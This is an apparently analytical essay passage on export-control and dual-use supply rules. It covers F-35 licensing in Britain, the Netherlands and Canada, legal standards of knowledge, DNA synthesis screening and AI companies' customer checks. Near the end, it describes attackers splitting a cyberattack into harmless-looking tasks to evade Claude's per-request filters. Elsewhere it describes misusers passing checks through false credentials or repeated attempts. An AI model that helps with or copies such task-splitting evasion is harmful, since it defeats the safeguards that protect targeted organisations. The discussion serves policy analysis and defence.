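The British government evidently thought the F-35 belonged in the bottom row of the table. But it has not published how many times larger than the harm a benefit must be to qualify for the exemption, and ministers decide case by case what is exceptional. If they accepted any benefit larger than the harm, the middle column would be the same as the column to its left.

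The best thing about the British approach is that it lets ministers be candid about risk. Vestner's work on the Arms Trade Treaty suggests that officials who must refuse an export whenever there is a clear risk have a reason not to find one. British ministers, by contrast, could record an unwelcome conclusion about Israel, act on it for other equipment and tell Parliament why they were treating the F-35 differently.

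One argument against letting benefits outweigh a clear risk is that a fixed limit is supposed to hold even when the reasons for ignoring it are strongest. The limit matters less when a government wants to sell a few rifles to an unimportant customer. If ministers may set it aside whenever an alliance or a major weapons programme is at stake, it will mostly restrain exports that matter little to them.

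Which side people take depends largely on their view of complicity and how far they trust ministers' estimates of the benefit. Someone who thinks a supplier must never knowingly contribute to serious abuses will reject the exemption even if the Defence Secretary was right about every consequence. A person who accepts balancing in principle could still prefer a limit without exemptions because the government estimated only one side of the balance.

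### Who applies the limit

The British and Dutch rules differ more in legal force than in wording. British ministers need only have regard to their criteria, while a Dutch decree makes the treaty and EU obligations binding in domestic law. Dutch campaigners could therefore ask a court to enforce the clear-risk criterion on behalf of civilians in Gaza, which Al-Haq did not get to do in Britain.

The Dutch courts have limited their own role, however. In *A Judicial Compromise* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholars Joop Voetelink and Marten Zwanenburg support the Supreme Court's restraint because ministers answer to parliament for foreign policy and may rely on secret information. In their view, a court should ask only whether the minister could reasonably have reached the decision. They add that EU states apply the criteria differently, which suggests that "clear risk" leaves ministers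 some discretion. A Dutch minister who wanted to resume exports could not cite NATO's needs, but could try to argue that the risk was no longer clear.

Voetelink and Zwanenburg are more critical of the finding that ministers need not reassess a licence. They think the purpose of the rules, together with the Geneva Conventions, could have supported a duty to reassess, as the Supreme Court's independent adviser had recommended. The lack of this duty is a serious gap for a general licence with no end date. A Dutch minister must apply the clear-risk test when reopening the licence, but may never have to apply it if they leave the licence alone, even after receiving alarming new evidence.

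## What a supplier must know about a recipient's intent

British and Dutch officials had months of reports on how Israel was fighting in Gaza. Most suppliers know far less about whoever wants their goods, and some would rather not find out. Rules on supply therefore have to settle how much a supplier must know before it has a duty to refuse, or at least to ask. Lawyers use four main standards:

- Actual knowledge: the supplier knows that the recipient will misuse the item.
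- Constructive knowledge: the supplier does not know, but a careful supplier in its position would have known.
- Awareness of a high probability: the supplier realises that misuse is very likely without being sure of it.
- Suspicion: the supplier has some reason to think that the recipient may intend misuse.

The standards differ in how likely the misuse must be and in whether the supplier is held responsible for facts it never looked for. A law can combine the two in any way. It might punish a supplier only for going ahead when it knew misuse was almost certain, or it might punish one for failing to notice a modest risk.

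### Knowledge in the Arms Trade Treaty

Article 6(3) of the treaty prohibits a transfer if the state "has knowledge at the time of authorization" that the arms "would be used" in genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. As Beijer points out, each state decides for itself how much awareness counts as knowledge and how much certainty the words "would be used" require.

The British government defended its F-35 exports by arguing that Article 6(3) of the Arms Trade Treaty requires actual knowledge (Secretary of State for Business and Trade, *Skeleton Argument of the Secretary of State*, 2025). It argued that states used the word "risk" in Article 7 and could have used it in Article 6(3) if they had wanted a test of risk. It added that a demanding test suits a prohibition that allows no exceptions. Control Arms (2026), a coalition that campaigns on the treaty, describes a related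 argument for requiring certainty or near certainty, which is that the drafters of the general rules on state complicity considered an "ought to have known" standard and rejected it.

The ICRC reads "knowledge" objectively, to include what a state can normally be expected to know from information it has or could reasonably get. On this reading, a state must refuse the transfer once it has "substantial grounds to believe" that the recipient would use the weapons for the listed crimes. According to Males and Steyn, Al-Haq went further and argued that constructive knowledge of a *risk* of such crimes is enough. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the treaty, because Article 7 already covers risk and would then apply to far fewer cases.

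States accept a wider standard of knowledge for the duty to prevent genocide. The International Court of Justice held in 2007 that a state's duty to act begins when it learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk, and the British government agrees. But that duty is to use whatever means are reasonably available, which leaves a government some choice, while Article 6(3) of the Arms Trade Treaty forbids the transfer.

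The two readings differ most over deliberate ignorance. If a licensing official receives photographs of bombed hospitals but leaves the envelope unopened, the official has no actual knowledge of what they show, and a literal reading of Article 6(3) could allow the transfer. On the ICRC's reading, the official already has the information and must act on it. The British government insisted that it had not "turned a blind eye", so it may have accepted that doing so would have weakened its case.

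Another gap is that Article 6(3) covers only what the state knows when it authorises the transfer. If alarming evidence arrives later, Article 7 only encourages the state to reassess. Similarly, the Dutch minister had no duty to reopen the general licence for F-35 parts.

### High probability in American export rules

American export regulations define knowledge more broadly, to include both positive knowledge and "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact exists or will exist. The authorities can infer this awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or shows "willful avoidance of facts". According to the legal blog NYU Compliance & Enforcement, the standard targets wilful blindness and has been in the export rules since 1996. American anti-bribery law has used it since 1988 against companies that pay bribes through agents.

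"High probability" has no official number. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the regulations, proposed replacing the phrase with "more likely than not" in its *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004). It said this would not change its practice, because companies already treated the two phrases as the same. On that reading, a high probability would be anything above 50%.

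The agency also wanted to treat an exporter as knowing whatever a reasonable person in the same situation would conclude. This would have covered careless exporters as well as wilfully blind ones. How much an exporter had to ask would have depended on its position, so a manufacturer that builds equipment to order for an industry it knows well would have had to inquire more thoroughly than a distributor of off-the-shelf parts. An exporter that found a warning sign, resolved it and reported everything to the agency before shipping could have gained protection from enforcement. American rules on investment abroad now list "reason to know" as a separate form of knowledge, after actual knowledge and awareness of a high probability (Code of Federal Regulations, *Knowledge*, 2024).

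A large company can be ignorant of a customer's intent without anyone planning it. The Export Law Blog notes that the definition of knowledge in export rules does not settle whether a company knows everything its employees know. For example, a salesperson may have visited a customer's missile factory while the colleague who approves shipments has seen only the order form.

Whether a company profits from asking about a buyer's intended use depends on the penalties for forbidden sales. Suppose a sale is worth 20 to the company, a proper inquiry costs 1, and there is a 30% chance that the inquiry would uncover a forbidden use and end the sale. A company that asks expects 0.7 × 20 − 1 = 13, while one that does not ask expects 20 if nobody punishes forbidden sales. If forbidden sales led to a penalty of 100 half the time, the company that does not ask would expect only 20 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 5,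 so it would do better to ask.

American companies may have had little to fear from the high-probability standard of knowledge. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Could Soon Make More Use of High-Probability Knowledge Standard, Advisers Say* (2025), a Senate report criticised the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for never having imposed significant penalties on companies that knew a breach was highly probable. Michael Huneke, an export lawyer, thought the wording of a recent penalty order might mean that BIS was about to rely on the standard more.

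### Suspicion and unlisted goods in the EU

EU exporters need a licence for any item on the EU's dual-use list, whoever the buyer is. No list can include everything that might help a weapons programme, so the EU regulation (European Union, 2021) also covers unlisted items intended for certain uses. These include chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, missiles that can carry them, and military purposes in a country under an arms embargo.

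An exporter needs a licence if the authorities inform it that the goods "are or may be intended" for such a use. If the exporter is aware that the buyer intends such a use, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. Member states may also require a licence if the exporter has "grounds for suspecting" that use.

EU member states are divided over whether a supplier's suspicion alone should trigger the licence requirement. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026) lists 16 states that have adopted this suspicion test, including Belgium, where it applies only in some regions. The 11 that have not include Germany, France and the Netherlands. A parallel rule covers unlisted surveillance tools that a buyer may want for repression or serious violations of human rights and international humanitarian law. Only 10 states apply the suspicion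 test under that rule. In Austria, for example, a company that suspects a customer of making chemical weapons needs a licence on that ground alone, but a company that suspects a customer of spying on dissidents does not.

The United States and the EU treat deliberate ignorance differently. American enforcers treat avoiding the facts as a kind of knowledge. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) explain that an exporter is "aware" only if it has positive knowledge of the intended misuse, and that a mere possibility is not enough. But the exporter must still take steps to learn enough to assess the risk.

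| Standard | Example | What follows | Deliberate ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Article 6(3), British reading | The state must refuse | Can work as an excuse |
| Constructive knowledge | Article 6(3), ICRC reading | The state must refuse | No excuse if the facts were reasonably available |
| High probability | US export regulations | Exporter may need a licence or be liable for a breach | Counts as evidence of knowledge |
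| Suspicion | EU unlisted goods, in 16 states | Exporter must apply for a licence | No help once grounds for suspicion exist |

The standards look less inconsistent alongside their consequences, because weak evidence is a good reason to check a customer more closely but a poor reason to refuse one permanently. In Austria, an exporter who suspects misuse must submit an application, which prompts closer review by an official. A state that has the knowledge described in Article 6(3) of the Arms Trade Treaty must refuse the transfer.

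### Certificates and inspections

Suppliers traditionally try to learn a recipient's plans by asking for an *end-user certificate*, a signed statement of who will use the goods and for what, but dishonest buyers sign these too. In the worked example from the first section, 1 recipient in 1,000 is a misuser. If every honest buyer signs and 95% of misusers do, the chance that a signatory is a misuser falls only from 0.1% to 0.095%. A certificate is more useful if the supplier confirms it with the ministry that supposedly issued it, or if it gives inspectors the right to visit later.

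Vestner found that few states make such visits. An inspection comes too late to prevent misuse of the first shipment, but it can help the supplier decide about the next one. The results are easy to misread, though. If inspectors visit the 100 shipments that worry them most and find problems with 20, the failure rate among all shipments could still be 1%. An inspection that finds no diversion doesn't rule out misuse either, because an army could have used its rifles on protesters the week before and still have every one in its proper place on the day of the visit.

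Random inspections would give a fairer estimate, but ruling out a small risk takes many of them. If 300 random inspections find no failures, the supplier can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that it is below the break-even probability of 1 in 2,001, the supplier would need about 6,000 inspections with no failures. A government that exports a few hundred shipments a year would need decades to reach that number.

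### Customer checks by DNA companies

Companies make synthetic DNA to order for laboratories. In 2002 scientists used DNA ordered this way to make a poliovirus, which showed that a buyer might be able to make a virus without having a sample of it. Many companies now compare orders with known dangerous sequences. If an order matches, the company should check that the customer is real and has a legitimate reason for wanting the DNA.

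Screening of nucleic acid synthesis orders was briefly close to compulsory in the United States. The federal government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, revised it in 2023, and then made the revised guidance a condition of federal research funding, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Parts of the requirement were due to take effect on 26 April 2025, according to the Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days later, an executive order directed agencies to revise or replace it. Epstein and colleagues described the path forward as uncertain.

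ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, voluntary guidance from the preparedness office of the US health department, recommends that companies verify the legitimacy of everyone who receives a dangerous sequence, including people to whom a customer passes it on. It also recommends that makers of benchtop DNA-printing machines check their buyers. But a company can save money by skipping these checks, which puts competitors that do them at a disadvantage. Checking a customer costs roughly ten times as much per order as checking the sequence alone.

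AI could make the checks much cheaper. In *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026), Acelas, Palya and colleagues gave five language models 41 customer profiles, each with a simulated order for a dangerous sequence. The models looked up the customer's institution, email domain, publications and any sanctions. The best of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with access to research and sanctions databases, passed 90% of the tests, compared with about 80% for human screeners. The cost per customer fell from $14.04 to $1.18, and most of the $1.18 paid for a person to review the results.

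Database access helped the models with most tasks but made them worse at finding a customer's earlier work, because they searched the web less and missed patents and news articles. Acelas and colleagues want a person to keep the final decision on whether to ship.

The 90% figure measures how well the models gathered and judged facts about a customer, not the share of misusers they would catch. A scientist who intended misuse but had a real post and a long list of publications would pass all of these checks.

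### Identity checks by AI companies

AI companies face the same difficulty when they loosen safeguards for verified users, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done or planned to do. An identity check connects an account to a person or organisation. This deters people who are unwilling to give their names, and it stops someone whose account the company has closed from opening another. But it reveals little about what the person wants, and the company may not know who is using the account, because a verified user can lend it or have it stolen. If a verified business builds the model into its own product, the AI company knows the business but not the business's customers, much as a supplier that sends aircraft parts to a shared pool may not know who will receive them.

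A DNA company learns little about a customer's intent after it ships an order, but a company that hosts its own AI model can keep comparing a verified user's requests with the stated purpose. If a hospital asks for help with medical software and then repeatedly uses the model to probe a power station's network, those requests are much better evidence of its intent than any form it filled in.

### What a check is worth

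Of a million requests like those in the worked example, 1,000 come from misusers and 999,000 from everyone else. A check flags 90% of the misusers' requests and 5% of the rest.

flagged: 900 misusers and 49,950 others

not flagged: 100 misusers and 949,050 others

| Group | Chance of misuse | Net result of supplying the group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 in 1,000 | −1,001,000 |
| Not flagged | About 1 in 9,500 | +749,050 |
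| Flagged | About 1.8%, or 1 in 57 | −1,750,050 |

Before the check, the chance of misuse is above the break-even probability, so an expected-value supplier refuses everyone. The check lets the supplier serve applicants who were not flagged and refuse the rest. The supplier gains 749,050 units this way, even though it still does not know for certain what any applicant intends.

But most flagged applicants are legitimate users. The check flags about 55 of them for each misuser it catches, so a flagged applicant has about a 1.8% chance of being a misuser. A supplier that refuses only when misuse is more likely than not therefore serves everybody, flagged or not, and its loss is the same 1,001,000 as without the check. For most flagged applicants to be misusers, a check that catches 90% of misusers would have to flag fewer than about 1 in 1,100 legitimate users. The American "high probability"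 standard leads to much the same result if it means anything above 50%.

A suspicion standard works better with a check of this kind. A flagged applicant is about 18 times as likely to be a misuser as the average applicant, which seems a fair ground for suspicion, and suspicion usually leads to a closer look. Suppose the supplier calls the institution of each flagged applicant, and this second check catches 99% of the misusers among them while wrongly rejecting 5% of the legitimate users. The supplier then turns away about 2,500 legitimate users instead of 49,950. It serves about 47,450 more of them and allows 9 more misuses, for a further net gain of about 29,450.

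The second check has to catch a larger share of misusers than the first. If it also caught only 90%, the people it cleared would include 90 misusers, or about 1 in 530. That is still well above the break-even probability, so the supplier should refuse everyone who passed.

### When misusers learn to pass

These results depend on the check continuing to catch misusers, who have good reason to study it. If they learn that a personal email address attracts scrutiny, they will get an institutional one. Most honest applicants won't switch, so the check will still flag 5% of them while catching fewer and fewer misusers.

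In the example, supplying the unflagged group is still worthwhile as long as the check catches more than about 52.5% of misusers. If it catches only half, 500 get through and do a million units of harm, slightly more than the 949,050 units of benefit. If it catches 5%, the same share as it wrongly flags among legitimate recipients, passing the check gives no information about intent, and the chance of misuse is back at 1 in 1,000.

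A misuser can get past a check by persistence alone, without any skill. Suppose misusers who fail the check try again under other names, with a 10% chance of success each time. After seven attempts, about 52% of them have got through, and serving the unflagged group does more harm than good. DNA companies and AI companies could prevent some of this by sharing the names of people they have refused, though an innocent customer refused by one company would then be under suspicion at all the others.

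The supplier may also be slow to notice that misusers have learned to pass its check, because a fall in the number of people it flags could also mean that misusers have given up. Testing the check with people who try to deceive it is more informative than looking at its past record. But these tests cover only the tricks that the testers thought of, and the most capable misusers, who can do the most damage, are the most likely to find others.

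### Judging a request by everyone who might send it

Sometimes a supplier cannot check a recipient's intent and has only a short message to judge by. In its January 2026 constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would work best as a policy for all of them. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one sender in a thousand, or one in a million, could use the answer to harm others. Other tasks are fine even if most senders have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to the rest is large.

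The break-even calculation compares the expected harm from misuse with the expected good from legitimate use. If one requester in a million would misuse the help, declining makes sense when a misuse does at least about a million times as much harm as a legitimate use does good. Helping can make sense even when 60% of requesters mean badly, provided a misuse does less than about two thirds as much harm as a legitimate use does good. For example, someone who asks how people pick locks might be a burglar, but the answer adds little harm because burglars can already pick locks or break a window, and it helps people who have locked themselves out.

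The method suits AI models particularly well. A licensing official at least sees an applicant's name and address, but a model that treats identical messages alike has to give the vaccine researcher and the would-be attacker the same answer to the question about antibodies.

Context changes who the senders are likely to be. People who send the antibody question through a vaccine company's internal software are probably a safer group than those who send it through a public website. A claim such as "I am a virologist" also changes the likely group, but less than it seems to, because anybody can type it. Once people know that the claim works, misusers will make it more often than virologists do.

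A policy can also change the group it applies to. If one model answers a dangerous question and its competitors refuse, people with bad intentions will move to the model that answers. A misuse rate measured before the policy would then be too low. The company has to estimate who will ask once people know the model answers, which is harder than counting who asks now.

A supplier that considers the whole population of people who might make a request can refuse it without accusing anyone. Under the constitution, Claude can decline a request while acknowledging that the person asking probably has a good reason. Legal standards of knowledge, by contrast, depend on evidence about one transaction, so a company with a million customers can be quite sure that some are misusers without "knowing" that any particular customer is one.

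### Recipients whom nobody can identify

The four rules give different answers when a supplier has only the misuse rate, and they respond differently to the result of a check.

| Rule | No check (0.1%) | Not flagged (0.011%) | Flagged (1.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing | Refuse | Supply | Refuse |
| Threshold of 50% | Supply | Supply | Supply |
| Threshold of 0.05% | Refuse | Supply | Refuse |
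| Precautionary | Refuse | Refuse until the supplier can show that misusers cannot easily pass | Refuse |
| Marginal risk | Depends on what misusers could get elsewhere | The same | The same |

A high threshold favours anonymous recipients more than the other rules do, much as the clear-risk test favoured the new army with no record. It can even encourage buyers to hide, because a buyer with a bad record does better by ordering through a new company that has none. Under a precautionary rule, the new company gets nothing until it explains who owns it, so honest buyers have a reason to disclose who they are. But this rule disadvantages honest people who can't prove much about themselves, such as a scientist at a small institute with no website.

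Balancing comes between the two, since the supplier treats the anonymous recipient as an average member of the group. A supplier using the marginal-risk rule cares less about who the recipients are than about what the misusers among them would do if refused. It still needs some idea of who they are, because a government laboratory has other ways to obtain a virus and a lone amateur may have none.

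### Judging people by their group or country

Any rule that relies on misuse rates raises a question of fairness, because the supplier has to choose which group's rate to use. Suppose 1 in 1,000 applicants from country X are misusers and 1 in 10,000 from country Y. An expected-value supplier with a break-even probability of 1 in 2,001 and no other information refuses everyone from X and serves everyone from Y. If 1,000 people apply from X and 10,000 from Y, each group contains one expected misuser. The supplier prevents half the expected misuse and turns away 999 legitimate users, all from X.

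Scientists refused because of their country's rate of misuse may have done nothing wrong, and they can't change where they come from. A supplier could answer that the victims of misuse have done nothing wrong either, and that a group with a higher rate is more dangerous on average. That answer depends on the rates being accurate, but estimates for rare misuse may come from a handful of cases or from prejudice. If suppliers always refuse a country's scientists, that country can't build a good record, so a mistaken rate can last for years.

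A check applied to individuals can still affect groups differently. In the DNA experiment, the models missed more warning signs about Chinese customers when they checked email domains, largely because researchers in China more often use personal addresses. A company could ask customers with personal addresses for some other proof, such as a letter from their institution or a call to a colleague, at no extra charge. Treating every personal address as suspicious would put most of the extra burden on honest Chinese researchers.

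A closer check, at $1.18 or even $14.04, usually costs far less than losing a legitimate user, so when a supplier refuses a whole country, it is often because it has not tried to tell the applicants apart. Where a good check exists, using it is fairer and has a better expected result than refusing everyone. Where none exists and one misuse could kill thousands, a supplier may still have to refuse people who are almost all innocent. It should at least give them a reason and a way to apply again with better evidence.

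## How risk is added up across many small transfers

A supplier can decide carefully on each transfer and still contribute to serious harm over the years. This can happen in three ways: independent risks add up as the number of transfers grows, some items are harmless alone but dangerous together, and when a recipient has several suppliers, each may see only its own share of what the recipient gets.

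### A thousand risks of 1 in 1,000

In the worked example from the first section, each request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misuse. If the requests are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* transfers ends in misuse is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Transfers | Chance of at least one misuse | Expected misuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 693 | Just over 50% | 0.693 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
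| 3,000 | 95% | 3 |

A supplier with a 50% limit approves every one of these transfers, but if it applied the same limit to the whole series, it would have to stop after the 692nd.

Under expected value, unlike the threshold rule, the supplier reaches the same decision about one transfer as about a thousand, provided the harms simply add. With a harm of 2,000 per misuse, each transfer has an expected net value of −1.001, and a thousand come to −1,001. With a harm of 500, each transfer is worth +0.499 and a thousand are worth +499, even though the chance of at least one misuse is still 63%. Applying the 50% limit to the whole series would therefore not repair the threshold rule. In the second case, the supplier would have to stop after the 692nd transfer merely because it had already made so many, although further transfers would still be worthwhile.

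Real transfers are often not independent. A thousand shipments to one army all depend on the same commanders. If there is a 0.1% chance that the commanders will misuse everything, the chance of any misuse stays at 0.1% however many shipments follow, but if they do, there are a thousand misuses. The expected number of misuses is one, the same as if each shipment carried an independent 0.1% risk. If a thousand simultaneous misuses are more than a thousand times as bad as one, for instance because they let the army overthrow a government, the supplier has to estimate the harm of the whole series.

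### Parts that do nothing alone

In the debate reproduced in openparliament.ca's *An Act to amend the Export and Import Permits Act*, Michael Chong, a Conservative member of Canada's parliament, listed some of the F-35 parts that Canadian factories make, including tail assemblies from Winnipeg, engine sensors from Ottawa and outboard wing assemblies from British Columbia. An official who assesses each part by itself will find no danger in any of them, even though the finished aircraft can drop bombs.

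Suppose a weapon does 2,000 units of harm and needs ten parts, each from a different supplier. Assessing each part on its own gives a harm of zero for every part. Dividing the total equally assigns 200 units to each supplier. But if every part is essential and nobody else makes any of them, any one supplier could prevent all 2,000 units by refusing.

The philosopher Derek Parfit rejected the equal division in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that people should ask both what difference their act makes and whether it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him, neither shot makes a difference, but each person acts wrongly because their shots together kill him. Parfit blamed only the smallest group whose members could have prevented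 the harm by all acting otherwise, so that a harmless bystander would not share the blame.

### Contributions too small to notice

Another mistake Parfit identifies is ignoring very small chances. If engineers disregarded any risk of one in a million, a reactor could contain many components that each had that chance of causing a catastrophe on a given day. With enough reactors, a catastrophe would come fairly soon.

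He also describes a thousand torturers who each press a button. Each press increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small for them to feel, but together the presses cause agony. Parfit concludes that each torturer acts wrongly if he knows that enough others will press their buttons too. This condition is important for suppliers because a company that does not know others are selling to the same customer is in a different position from one that has seen all the customer's orders.

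Shelly Kagan, in "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011), tried to reach similar conclusions from expected value alone. Suppose an army carries out one raid for every 1,000 shells it receives, each raid does 500 units of harm, and suppliers send shells in batches of 10. One batch in every hundred triggers a raid, and the rest change nothing. A supplier that doesn't know how many shells the army has in stock should count 1/100 × 500 = 5 units of expected harm for its batch, which equals the average harm per batch. Kagan thought that cases of supposedly imperceptible harm also contain such triggers.

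Julia Nefsky replied the same year that Kagan had not shown that every such case contains a trigger. Mark Budolfson made the more practical objection in 2019 that real supply chains have slack. If the army keeps a large surplus and plans its raids without checking its stocks, one more batch may have far less than a 1 in 100 chance of causing a raid, so the average is too high. The average is still a sensible starting point for a supplier that knows nothing about the slack, but a government with good intelligence on the army's stocks should be able to estimate the risk more accurately.

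### Destabilising accumulations of arms

Governments have one test that covers a recipient's whole arsenal. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among about forty states, aims to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of conventional weapons. Under its guidance, members should consider the buyer's motives, the regional balance of forces, what the buyer's military can do and how it is acquiring equipment. Every six months, members also tell one another about their deliveries of major weapons to non-members.

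This addresses the right quantity, but the members have not put a number on "destabilising", and each still makes its own licensing decisions. Suppose ten states each want to sell 30 tanks to a country, and an imbalance becomes dangerous above 200. The seventh sale would bring the total to 210, but if reports arrive only twice a year, several states may agree to sales before any of them knows the total.

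### General licences

Governments mostly use general licences to save work on recipients they trust, although approving a whole stream of transfers in one decision ought to make totals easier to judge. In a speech on openparliament.ca, a Canadian government speaker defended faster licensing of lower-risk goods for countries with similarly strong controls, so that trade can move quickly. Officials have limited time, and spending less of it on routine shipments to countries like Norway leaves more for doubtful ones.

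The danger is that nobody reviews the continuing transfers again. Project Ploughshares notes that British open general licences still require officials to apply the national criteria, and that the government publishes the authorisations. Most of the trade under Canada's arrangement with the United States has neither safeguard.

### Canada's exemption for the United States

Most military goods can go from Canada to the United States without an individual permit. According to Chong, the United States is the only country with this exemption, and it may re-export the goods without Canada's approval. A general permit from 2019 covers complete weapons systems. Canada's substantial-risk test applies when a minister decides on a permit, so it does not apply to goods that don't need one.

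Project Ploughshares believes that exempt exports make up most of Canada's arms exports, while JURIST's *Canadian MPs reject arms oversight bill* puts them at roughly half. The disagreement is hard to settle because exempt shipments leave no official record.

The campaign coalition Arms Embargo Now tried to fill the gap with commercial shipping data. According to JURIST, it found 360 shipments of aircraft parts from Canada to the F-35 factory in Fort Worth, Texas, between September 2023 and August 2025. It also found 34 later shipments of aircraft components from the manufacturer's American sites to Israel's defence ministry, air force and arms companies, as well as 150 shipments of Canadian explosives and flammable materials to American ammunition plants. This is good evidence of a route from Canada to Israel, but weaker evidence about any particular part, because the components that leave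 a factory may not be the ones that entered it.

Jenny Kwan, a New Democratic Party MP, introduced Bill C-233 in September 2025 to end the exemption. The bill would have required permits for arms going to the United States, banned general permits for arms, treated necessary components as arms and required an annual report to parliament. The House of Commons defeated it on 11 March 2026 by 295 votes to 22. Fifteen Liberals, all six New Democrats and the Green leader, Elizabeth May, voted for it.

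The government's case was partly about trust and partly about workload. Rob Oliphant, speaking for the government in November 2025, called the exemption a product of shared continental defence and said that Canada gives permit-free access to fewer countries than its allies do. The government also warned that the bill's definition of arms could cover nuts, bolts and steel, and that private buyers in most countries cannot get an official end-use certificate. Conservatives feared that the bill would stop F-35 parts reaching Texas and drive defence companies out of Canada.

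Supporters answered that the Arms Trade Treaty does not let a state exempt an entire country from assessment, even a close ally. Project Ploughshares added that the United States has not joined the treaty and supplies some users whom Canada would refuse. Former ministers Lloyd Axworthy and Allan Rock wrote that factories would keep operating and that military aid to Ukraine goes through a separate process. Kwan thought a committee could have fixed the drafting problems, which seems right for the nuts and bolts.

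Both sides overstated their case about the bill's effects. Kwan said companies that complied with the treaty had nothing to worry about, while the foreign minister, Anita Anand, said the bill would "decimate Canada's defence industry". Some companies would have lost business if officials had refused many shipments. If officials had refused hardly any, the bill would have improved the public record but directly prevented little harm.

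The bill would have replaced an exemption that nobody reviews with hundreds of individual permit reviews, each of which could also have missed the accumulated risk. Suppose each of the 360 aircraft shipments had a 1% chance of contributing to a serious violation. An official who refused only shipments with a risk above 25% would have approved all 360, although the chance of at least one contributing would have been about 97% if the risks were independent. A yearly assessment of the whole F-35 trade would have addressed the accumulated risk more directly, probably with less work, and could have used figures from the bill's annual report.

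### Shared records for DNA orders

A customer can divide an order for synthetic DNA among several companies so that no company sees the whole order. Customer checks help, but a company that checks its customers thoroughly still doesn't know what they bought elsewhere.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new DNA screening policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Washington security organisation NTI, explains that people who receive federal life sciences money will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The 2024 framework also required records, but EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025) describes how companies vouched for their own compliance. The new policy has outside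 testing, and a buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

Records that each company keeps separately mainly help investigators after something has gone wrong. Detecting a dangerous order split among several companies in time requires a shared record. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* would create one. Companies would send information about potentially dangerous orders to a system run by the Commerce Department or an independent organisation, which would look for orders split among companies. The bill calls for "privacy-preserving" submission, because a list of a drug company's orders could reveal what it is developing, and would protect customer information from public records requests. It would cover every company that sells synthetic DNA in the United States, whoever pays for the research. Regulators would test companies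 at random, and a company that broke the rules could face a penalty of up to $750,000.

Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Senate bill in January 2026. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) records a House bill on the same subject, dated 31 August and sent to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Neither had become law by 12 November, when NTI urged Congress to merge them and pass the result early in its next term. If the bills do not pass before the present Congress ends in January 2027, they will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

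The bill has support from companies it would regulate. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA manufacturer, calls the current voluntary system "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI have signed an open letter for mandatory screening and recordkeeping, as have DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Careful manufacturers would benefit commercially if their rivals had to bear the same costs, but that is no reason to doubt what they say about the gap in the voluntary system.

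An American record would still be incomplete. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. The value of a shared record therefore depends partly on whether other governments join it or build compatible records.

### Watching an account instead of a request

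An AI company that hosts its own model has an easier job, because it can see everything that one account asks for. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations. They had broken the attack into small tasks that looked harmless out of context. A filter that checks one request at a time is poorly suited to detecting such an attack. Anthropic investigated the pattern of activity and closed the accounts.

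Weak evidence accumulates as small risks do. Suppose 1 user in 1,000 is a misuser, and misusers are twice as likely as others to send a certain kind of request. After one such request, the chance that the sender is a misuser is only about 0.2%. After ten, if each is independent evidence, the odds have grown by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the chance is about 51%. The series might justify a careful review of the account, even though no single request would justify closing it.

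But the ten requests will rarely be independent evidence. A security researcher may ask about software flaws all day because that is her job, and her tenth question reveals little that the first did not. A company that multiplied the odds as if each request were independent would suspect its most active legitimate users. Tracking requests over time also requires a company to keep conversations for longer, which reduces users' privacy somewhat, and the company still cannot see what the same person does under another name or with a rival's model. The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor requests that people run on their own computers.

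### Choosing the unit

Every rule for adding up risk needs a unit, meaning the set of transfers that the supplier judges together.

| Unit | What the supplier adds up | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Nothing | Any build-up |
| Recipient | Everything one user has received | Purchases under other names, and harm spread across many users |
| Programme | All transfers under one licence or to one shared stock | Other programmes that serve the same recipient |
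| Period | All transfers in, say, a year | Slow growth over many years |

Under a threshold rule, the decision can depend on whether risk is measured per shipment, per year or over a longer period. A supplier that makes 600 transfers a year at a risk of 0.1% each has a 45% chance of at least one misuse in any year, so it always stays under a yearly limit of 50%. Over ten years the chance is 99.8%, which would exceed the same limit applied to the whole decade. A supplier can sometimes avoid a refusal by dividing a shipment or shortening the period.

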